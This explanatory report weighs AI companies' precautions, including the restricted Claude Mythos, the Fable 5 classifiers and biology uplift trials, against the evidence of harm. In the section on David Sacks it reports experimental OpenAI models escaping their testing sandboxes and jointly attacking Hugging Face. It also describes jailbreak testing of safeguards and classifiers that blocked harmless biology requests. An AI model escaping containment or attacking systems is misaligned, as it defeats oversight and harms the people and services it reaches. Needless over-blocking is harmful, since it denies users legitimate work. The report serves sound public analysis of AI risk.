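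In May, the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the company simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three.

OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2 were based on harms it could imagine, whereas the evidence that Mythos was dangerous included flaws that maintainers had confirmed and tests that outsiders had run. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious in open-source software. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. Its raw totals should therefore be discounted by more than a third, which would still leave thousands of serious flaws.

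### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to its existing security partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity and most topics in biology and chemistry. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. In early use, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

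Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. In a separate programme that paid outsiders to break the safeguards, participants found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent such methods altogether, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could notice them.

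Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market flotation just over a week earlier.

The speed of the change is somewhat suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. The interval was even shorter, because Anthropic had repeated that no company had adequate safeguards only 18 days before the release. Perhaps the last tests of the classifiers finished in those 18 days, or perhaps the May statement was stronger than the facts justified. Anthropic's explanation,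 that it had been improving the safeguards for months, is consistent with both possibilities.

### The critics

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, recalled that people had panicked in April and that Anthropic's valuation had then leapt. Two months later, he wrote, "the world has not ended", and the company had added some guardrails to the model and "pushed it out the door". He noted that several of the same names were on the GPT-2 announcement, and accused those people of repeating a "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

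The world has not ended after two months, but that is weak evidence about how dangerous Claude Mythos is, because only selected organisations had the model in that time and the forecast was not that the world would end. A period without harm under a strong precaution should barely change anyone's belief in the hazard. GPT-2's uneventful years were evidence against its danger because the full model was freely available.

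The last step of the pattern also fits the facts poorly. Anthropic had withheld a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, and it did not release that ability in June, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October, Anthropic widened access for security professionals through a three-tier programme, for which they must apply. So the company still restricted the hazardous part of the model six months after the warning. A critic can reasonably doubt whether the classifiers are good enough, but changing a safeguard is not an admission that none was needed.

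Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, made a more careful objection in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* He pointed out that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 exploitable flaws found by Opus 4.6, which was publicly available. The new announcement was much the same, with "thousands" in place of 500. Newport considered the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym "solid incremental progress", not a nightmarish leap.

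Benchmark scores can make a change look smaller than it is. The same rise means that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The number of working attacks rose far more, from two to 181. But the AI Security Institute's comparison, an average of 22 steps against 16, supports Newport's view that the model was a strong advance in line with earlier progress. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman likewise observed a sudden improvement in AI-written reports of flaws about a month earlier, probably because of models that were already public.

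Newport also cited tests in which small, cheap models found the same flaws as Mythos. A reader replied beneath the essay that the security company Aisle had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program. Aisle had described its results as an upper limit on what the small models would achieve without such help. The reader added that Newport had counted this experiment twice, once directly and once through the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who had been citing Aisle's work. The tests are therefore poor evidence that small models could have replaced Mythos.

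Newport accepts that language models have created significant security concerns, but objects to presenting Mythos as the moment they began. If that is right, the sceptics underestimate the hazard, but restricting Mythos did less to reduce it than defenders of the restriction think, because would-be attackers already had Opus 4.6.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The institute's simulations do not settle this, because they tested carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws. Results from the browser maker Mozilla are more relevant. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, though some of the increase may be due to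 a harder search. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details is fair, although publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

### What the restriction may have prevented

To know what the restriction achieved, one would have to compare what happened in 2026 with what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everybody in April without safeguards. Nobody can make that comparison directly, but the repairs, the rival models and the later attacks provide some evidence.

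#### Repairs

The repairs were slow in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. The figures below come from Anthropic's May update; the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published two days before Fable 5's release; and the security firm VulnCheck, which examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws about five months into the project.

| When | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed |
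|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| 7 June | 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% |
| About September | 2,736 flaws in the ledger | 202 | 7% |

The rows count different things, so the fall from 14% to 6% need not mean that repair slowed down. Anthropic also warned that its count was probably too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. In May it could also point out that maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, but that explanation was weaker by September. Anthropic's ledger also contained 245 withdrawn entries, more than the number fixed, and by VulnCheck's count it covered barely a tenth of the project's 26,153 findings.

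Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the reports and write the fixes. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to fix.

Companies repairing their own software did better. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached users in a single release, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one update. The project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic did not say how many of those the partners had fixed, which is the most important number here.

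The head start was real but uneven, and it had produced few open-source repairs by the June release. This weakens Anthropic's claim to have secured critical software in time. But it also suggests that an unrestricted release in April would have been more dangerous than the critics think, because attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through their first reports.

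Fable 5's classifiers therefore provided most of the protection in June. If the delay had been only for repairs, June would have been much too early to end it.

#### Comparable models

A restriction by one company is useful only until another company offers the same ability. Anthropic wrote in April that it expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people less careful in using them.

They did spread quickly. By 13 May, the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as the newer Mythos. Mythos did better, but according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast. In February, the institute had shortened its forecast of how long AI models' cyber abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7. Five weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had at least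 one close competitor.

This means the restriction kept Mythos's abilities scarce for a few weeks or months at most, and the benefit depended on what defenders did with that time. The restriction could still be useful, since a few weeks may be enough to repair a browser used by hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had no say in a second company's decision about its own model. GPT-2's abilities were also scarce only briefly, because other groups copied it within months, but nobody had anything to repair during the delay.

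#### The PHP emergency and later attacks

The PHP2Shell emergency came four months after the release of Fable 5. It supports part of the Mythos warning, because researchers using AI had turned old flaws in widely used software into working attacks. But it is a poor test of the decision to restrict Mythos, because the researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's report on the emergency patches. Those models could expose the flaws whether or not Mythos was released.

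The episode doesn't show how many attacks Anthropic prevented. The researchers who found the flaws reported them, whereas the danger Anthropic described was that an attacker would find such flaws first and tell nobody. The quiet October is therefore weak evidence against that danger. The more damaging attack in early November is also weak evidence for it, because by then attackers were using flaws that the maintainers had already made public.

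Rushed repairs can themselves cause failures. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and Fortune used the word "vulnpocalypse" in a headline. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. However, the US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws, many of which AI is now finding. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. So one of these failures was a side effect of precaution, like the Pentagon's loss of satellite data during the Y2K repairs. Nothing links it to Mythos in particular, and it would be careless to blame Anthropic's warning for the week's outages, or to credit the warning if there had been none.

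### Was the danger absent, or was the warning convenient?

Critics of Anthropic often conflate the charge that Mythos was not dangerous with the charge that the company profited from saying it was. Marcus argues from the leap in Anthropic's valuation that everyone had been fooled, but a company can profit from a warning that is true, as smoke alarm makers do when they warn about house fires.

The company's interest in publicity affects how much its warning should change someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a new model is 50% likely to be dangerous. A company that cared only about accuracy might warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate to 90%. A company that liked publicity might also warn about 90% of dangerous models, but about 60% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate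 only to 60%. If a company warned about every model, its warning should leave the estimate at 50%.

A self-interested warning may deserve to be ignored, but it is not evidence of safety, so it should not lower a listener's estimate of the danger. By this reasoning, Newport is right to advise discounting almost entirely what AI companies claim until somebody verifies it. That makes the independent checks decisive, because Anthropic's valuation had no effect on whether its model could finish the British institute's simulation.

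There is good evidence that holding Claude Mythos back was convenient for Anthropic. The announcement brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and its partners were large companies that would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was warranted.

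Under the restriction, Anthropic also gave up public sales of its best model for two months, and it then released a version with filters that it admitted would frustrate users by blocking harmless requests. A company interested only in publicity could have restricted the model in April for the headlines and released it without filters in June. These choices do not prove good motives, since filters also protect a company from scandal before a stock market listing. Outsiders can seldom tell such motives apart, but they can judge the precaution without doing so.

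The warning about GPT-2 was convenient for OpenAI, then a little-known research group, because it drew press attention from around the world, and the model posed almost no danger. People who remember this have reason to ask AI companies for more than a list of possible crimes. In 2026 Anthropic supplied more for Mythos, including software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and access for outside testers. Given what was known in April, restricting Mythos was the better-founded decision by a wide margin, though the benefit of both restrictions remains uncertain.

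Anthropic could still have made its warning easier to check. In May it predicted that exploiting flawed software would soon become "dramatically cheaper and easier" for almost anyone if somebody released an equally capable model without safeguards, but it gave no date or quantity. If it had forecast how many more break-ins to expect, and within how many months of such a release, Marcus could have held the company to that forecast, and the company could have cited it in reply if he turned out to be wrong.

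## Biological-weapons safeguards on AI models

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, although it did not know whether the model could help anyone do so. It had much more evidence when it restricted Mythos, because maintainers had confirmed software flaws it could point to. OpenAI took a step similar to the Opus 4 safeguards in July 2025. No biological attack carried out with an AI model's help has come to light since. Researchers can also gather evidence by running trials in which some people get a model's help and others do not.

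### A precaution ahead of the evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for releasing models, sets thresholds of dangerous ability. It requires stricter protections for any model that reaches a threshold, or that the company cannot yet show to be well below it. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but was applying it anyway.

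ASL-3 includes classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop the model from guiding someone through a long project, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. ASL-3 also includes more than 100 measures against theft of the model's files, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, under the ordinary standard.

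When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said the next one might need ASL-3 protections. Applying them early gave its staff time to find flaws before the protections were needed. Anthropic also said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision by showing that its models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. But such trials had typically involved only eight to ten people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants in a real laboratory that found no sign of a benefit.

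On 17 July 2025, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. This meant that it could significantly help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and called its approach precautionary. It used almost the same words for GPT-5 soon afterwards.

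The test results behind the decision were mixed. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the new system answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, but did about as well as o3 on several others. The two were similar overall, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. OpenAI had released o3 in April without classing it as High. If the two were equally dangerous, either o3 had needed the precaution three months earlier or the new system did not need it.

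*Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But a lack of definitive evidence is not a good enough reason on its own, because it could justify any precaution. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions were reasonable for more specific reasons. Both companies had test results that suggested danger but did not establish it. The possible harm was enormous, the classifiers affected few legitimate users, and either company could switch them off. If Anthropic had blocked all questions about biology in May 2025 on the same evidence, the decision would have been much harder to defend.

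### What the safeguards have cost users

Anthropic had stronger evidence in June 2026, when it did block Claude Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions by having classifiers pass them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests had found that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift", meaning help beyond what people could do without the model, to somebody developing a biological weapon. The company accepted that the block would hinder legitimate users because it thought the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

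Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs users' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

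On 7 August, Anthropic announced a rewritten classifier that, in its tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The company said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If so, it soon considered at least about 85% of the biology requests that the June version had sent to the weaker model safe to answer. The unnecessary restrictions mostly affected people asking about their symptoms or laboratory results, and lasted about two months.

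The safeguards still hinder professional biologists. In August, Fable 5 would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, which made it unusable for most drug development. This harm is as hard to observe as the benefit, since nobody can identify a medicine that a company would have found sooner with the model's help. Counting only visible results, as some critics do with the absence of attacks and some defenders do with annoyed users, therefore misses the main benefit of the safeguards and much of their harm.

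In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its next model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company was somewhat uncertain of this judgment and kept the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the current arrangement. Fable keeps strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

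Anthropic's answer therefore went from "not yet determined" to "yes" in about sixteen months. The later finding concerned far more capable models, so it does not make the May 2025 decision any better. It does support Anthropic's forecast at the time that models would soon need such protection. But Anthropic itself judged that the forecast had come true, so tests by other people carry more weight.

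### Testing the hazard without waiting for an attack

Uplift trials deliberately create the exposure they study, as did the tests that fed recombinant bacteria to mice. Researchers assign some people to use AI models and others to use only the internet, and give both groups tasks that resemble parts of dangerous work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Three tasks formed a core sequence modelling how scientists make a virus from its genetic code, and none of the five involved a dangerous virus. Participants received training only in safety rules and how to use AI models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants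 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet.

Four of those 77 people completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the trial roughly shows what novices could have done in 2025 without ASL-3. On this evidence, the safeguards probably averted little harm by novices in their first months. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, so Anthropic could not have used it when it made its decision.

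So few people finished that the data fit anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. Other measures suggested a benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a combined analysis of all the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

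Tests done on a computer gave very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some participants had experience testing language models, and all knew which group they were in, so the true effect on ordinary novices may be smaller, but these flaws are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

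The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Neither trial tested that group separately on a large scale.

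| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; more progress on most steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

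In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one of the tasks, they read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They found that only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many people had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Poor laboratory technique had looked like the main obstacle because Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones, yet only 12 succeeded.

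The models had given much of the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. No one has confirmed it by repeating the trial with newer models.

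The largest of these trials by number of teams, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, was more reassuring. 527 teams played attackers, and 67 specialists judged their work without knowing which teams had the model's help. Overall, that help fell below the level the researchers had set as worrying, and biology was the area of least concern. Whether this conflicts with Anthropic's finding of significant uplift depends partly on differences between the models and partly on the threshold each group used.

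Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about fifteen years, examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real danger in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). A trial can measure how much better people do a task with a model's help, but not how many people want to do harm or how many would fail at a later stage that the trial left out.

### Open-weight models as a comparison group

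Open-weight models look like a natural comparison group because once people have the files, the maker cannot enforce classifiers, and users can retrain a model until it stops refusing requests. A sceptic can therefore argue that there is already evidence of what happens without safeguards. People have had capable models without working safeguards for some time, and no known attack has followed.

The argument has the right form, since the countries that did little about Y2K were useful evidence for the same reason. But those countries all faced the hazard on the same night, whereas a biological attack could happen at any time and would be very rare even if AI made it more likely.

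Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious biological attack would happen once in 50 years on average without AI and once in 10 years with unprotected AI. This fivefold increase would be disastrous for public safety. Over 18 months, about the time since Anthropic adopted ASL-3, one would expect 0.03 attacks at the lower rate and 0.15 at the higher. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.03), or about 97%, at the lower rate and e^(−0.15), or about 86%, at the higher. So 18 months without an attack would be likely at either rate.

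| Time without an attack | Chance of this if AI has no effect | Chance of this if AI raises the rate fivefold | Belief in the fivefold effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| 5 years | 90% | 61% | 40% |
| 10 years | 82% | 37% | 31% |
| 25 years | 61% | 8% | 12% |

A person who starts at even odds should barely change their estimate after 18 quiet months, and would need about 27 quiet years to lower it to 10%. Few people would want to wait that long to learn whether a safeguard was necessary, and the models would have changed greatly by then.

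Eighteen months without an attack is evidence against very large effects. If unprotected AI caused an average of one attack a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 22%, so someone who thought an effect that large was 50% likely should lower their estimate to about 19%. Anyone who predicted that open-weight models would quickly make biological attacks common was probably wrong.

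The absence of an attack doesn't show that the safeguards worked, either. At the invented rates, even perfect safeguards on every model would make the difference between an attack and no attack in only about 11% of 18-month periods. In the rest, the outcome would be the same with or without them.

The real comparison is weaker than the example. Open-weight models usually reach a given ability some months after the leading closed ones, so people have had unprotected equivalents of Opus 4 for less than 18 months, and an attacker would need time to prepare. Attempts that stop short of an attack should be more common than attacks, so people should learn from them more quickly. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support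 biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses.

Scientists also do such experiments for legitimate reasons, and Anthropic could not be sure what the users intended, so it would be a mistake to count the five cases as averted attacks. Anthropic was worried that researchers linked to hostile states were routinely getting around its access controls, but it said the cases were not evidence of imminent threats for which Claude was providing uplift.

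Sceptics can make a stronger argument from open-weight models by asking how much a safeguard on one model helps when an attacker can use another. If an unprotected model is nearly as good, classifiers on Claude or ChatGPT prevent only the extra harm that those models would have made possible. This extra harm is the marginal risk, which researchers can measure without waiting for an attack.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned a hypothetical biological project, some with an early version of Beam and others with an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans on 14 points. The trial was too small for the difference in scores between the two groups to be statistically meaningful, and nobody tested whether any plan would work in a laboratory. Reflection, which is preparing to release a new model in November, used the trial as only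 one part of its assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can hide how much the total risk grows over many releases. Suppose each new open-weight model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last one. No company would find its own release alarming, yet after seven releases the attacker's chance of success would have nearly doubled. A comparison with the internet alone, like the one Hong and colleagues made, would show the whole increase.

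### Whether weapons are too hard to make

Sceptics have a stronger argument that does not depend on the absence of attacks. They say a lack of information has never been the main obstacle to biological weapons, because making one takes practical skill that people learn from other people. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this skill, which includes muscle memory and a feel for when something is going wrong, comes from hands-on mentorship, not from reading the entire internet.

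Past attacks give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If that kind of expertise is the bottleneck, a chatbot that explains things well does not remove it. Hong and colleagues' main result also fits this view, as does the participants' preference for YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work.

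Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the argument lumps together very different skills. People can learn routine techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the routine skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. The paper does not spell out the route, for good reason, so outsiders cannot easily check whether routine skills are enough.

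The laboratory trial also offers them some support. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI, though the tasks fell far short of building a weapon. Practical skill is therefore a real barrier, but overcoming it does not always require a mentor.

Sceptics can also cite those graduation figures. If more than a hundred thousand people a year gain basic laboratory skill and attacks remain this rare, the main limit may be how few people want to kill, and AI does not give people that wish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two million people already have enough skill and that each has a one in 100 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. That gives an average of one attack in 50 years. If the people who gained this skill from AI were no more dangerous than biology graduates, there would have to be eight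 million of them to raise the rate to one attack in 10 years.

But the people who gain a dangerous ability from AI may not resemble biology graduates. Someone who already wants a weapon has a reason to spend months asking a model for help, while most biology students have never considered it. If each such person had a one in 1,000 chance of success per year, 80 of them would produce the same increase. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many people want a weapon and lack only skill that a model can supply, which no trial with student volunteers can measure.

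Researchers can still test how much skill a model supplies by repeating the eight-week trial with 2026 models, their classifiers off. The AI group should again finish at about the same rate as the internet group if hands-on skill is the bottleneck, but many more of the AI group should finish if the bottleneck was bad advice. The result would also show whether biologists should keep putting up with refusals. To account for the review's point about university training, the trial should include a group of biology graduates, who are closer than complete beginners to the person with a basic technical background whom Anthropic now says its models could help.

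## Whether years without catastrophe have weakened support for AI safeguards

Since 2025, politicians, investors and commentators have argued that events have disproved the warnings about AI. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, had already said at a conference in December 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". If he was right, the preparedness paradox should apply, and support for safeguards should have fallen as years passed without catastrophe.

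American polls show no such fall. Governments and companies have loosened several safeguards, but they mostly gave competition, cost or politics as the reason.

### Sacks and the runaway model

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is a mocking name for somebody who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) The post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full, is mainly about the forecast of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a superintelligence. Sacks pointed out that five American companies were instead overtaking one another, with models that scored about the same on the usual tests. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, the main lesson was that one model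 dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

This is a much better argument than the observation that the world has not ended, because a rapid take-off would have made such a close race unlikely. Its strength depends on when the take-off was expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a take-off is 50% likely. If they had been 90% sure that any take-off would be visible by August 2025, the close race should lower their estimate to about 9%. If they thought it equally likely to start in any of the next ten years, one year of close racing should lower their estimate only to about 47%. Sacks had good evidence against forecasts of an early take-off, and he conceded that the situation "could change".

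In most versions of the theory, take-off begins only when AI can do much of the work of AI research. Until then, Sacks and his opponents should both expect a close race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors as a reason to slow down, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Companies can lose control of their models even if no one company pulls far ahead. Sacks expected several strong companies to balance one another, but five companies with similar models also have five chances to lose control of one. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but an AI system can also do harm while pursuing an objective that people gave it. Eleven months after his remarks, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together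 attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) recounts.

### Forecasts with dates

When a dated forecast fails, people have a fair reason to trust the forecaster less. The anonymous website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects such failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

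These failures are good evidence that AI researchers have often expected too much too soon, but they are little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The site sorts its entries under general intelligence, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society, with no heading for catastrophe. Some forecasts were wrong only about timing. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, and a computer beat the champion in 1997.

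Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable. But experts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. A poor forecasting record is a reason to be cautious about any AI forecast, including a reassuring one.

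Warnings about jobs are the easiest to check, because statisticians count jobs. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, uses a mistaken forecast about one occupation to question the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years or perhaps ten, and hospitals are still training them. The Washington Examiner's article *The AI 'job apocalypse' that never came* answers warnings of mass unemployment with research by the investment company Vanguard. Whether or not Vanguard's figures are accurate, employment data are the right evidence for that question, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape control.

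Dated forecasts of catastrophe that have failed are much harder to find. Around the end of 2024, one advocate of AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI disaster that events had disproved, and received none that qualified. The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the advocate's views.

In 2023 the Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, on the grounds that such models might pose an existential risk. Developers had already released models above that level, and no disaster followed. People who hear many such proposals may misremember them as predictions of disaster, as they did with GPT-2.

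The same advocate accepted that if no AI able to disempower humanity appeared within ten years, critics could fairly say the movement had cried wolf. Few people on either side of the dispute have set themselves such a deadline.

Amodei came close to making a testable prediction on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the whole internet, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the internet is still working when that period ends in September 2027, Amodei could say that the guardrails held or that nobody used the capability, and critics could say that he was wrong. A test on a simulated network could settle, without waiting for an attack, whether AI agents have the capability.

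### A history of false alarms

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues from a much longer record in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He recalls that after the First World War leaders expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation with chemical weapons. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving inevitably towards nuclear war. Neither happened, and Mueller expects the same of the catastrophes people fear from AI. Similarly, Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, says that apocalyptic warnings are common in the history of technology.

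In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun drew up lists of technologies that people had once feared, including fire, the printing press and trains. Critics usually reply that such lists suffer from survivorship bias because they include only technologies that turned out to be safe. The lists omit airships, CFCs and some pesticides, although people correctly warned about those too. The old fears also differed in kind. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel caused madness, but no serious scientist thought that trains would end the human race.

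The reply removes one reason to think AI is safe, but it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous. To find one, somebody would have to collect warnings in general and count how many were right. The European Environment Agency made a start in 2013, when it published a study of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. It judged only four to be clear examples, including the swine flu campaign of 1976. The agency favours precaution, and many of the other cases were still unsettled, so the true share is probably higher than four in 88. Even so, a warning's reputation as a false alarm is not good evidence that it was false.

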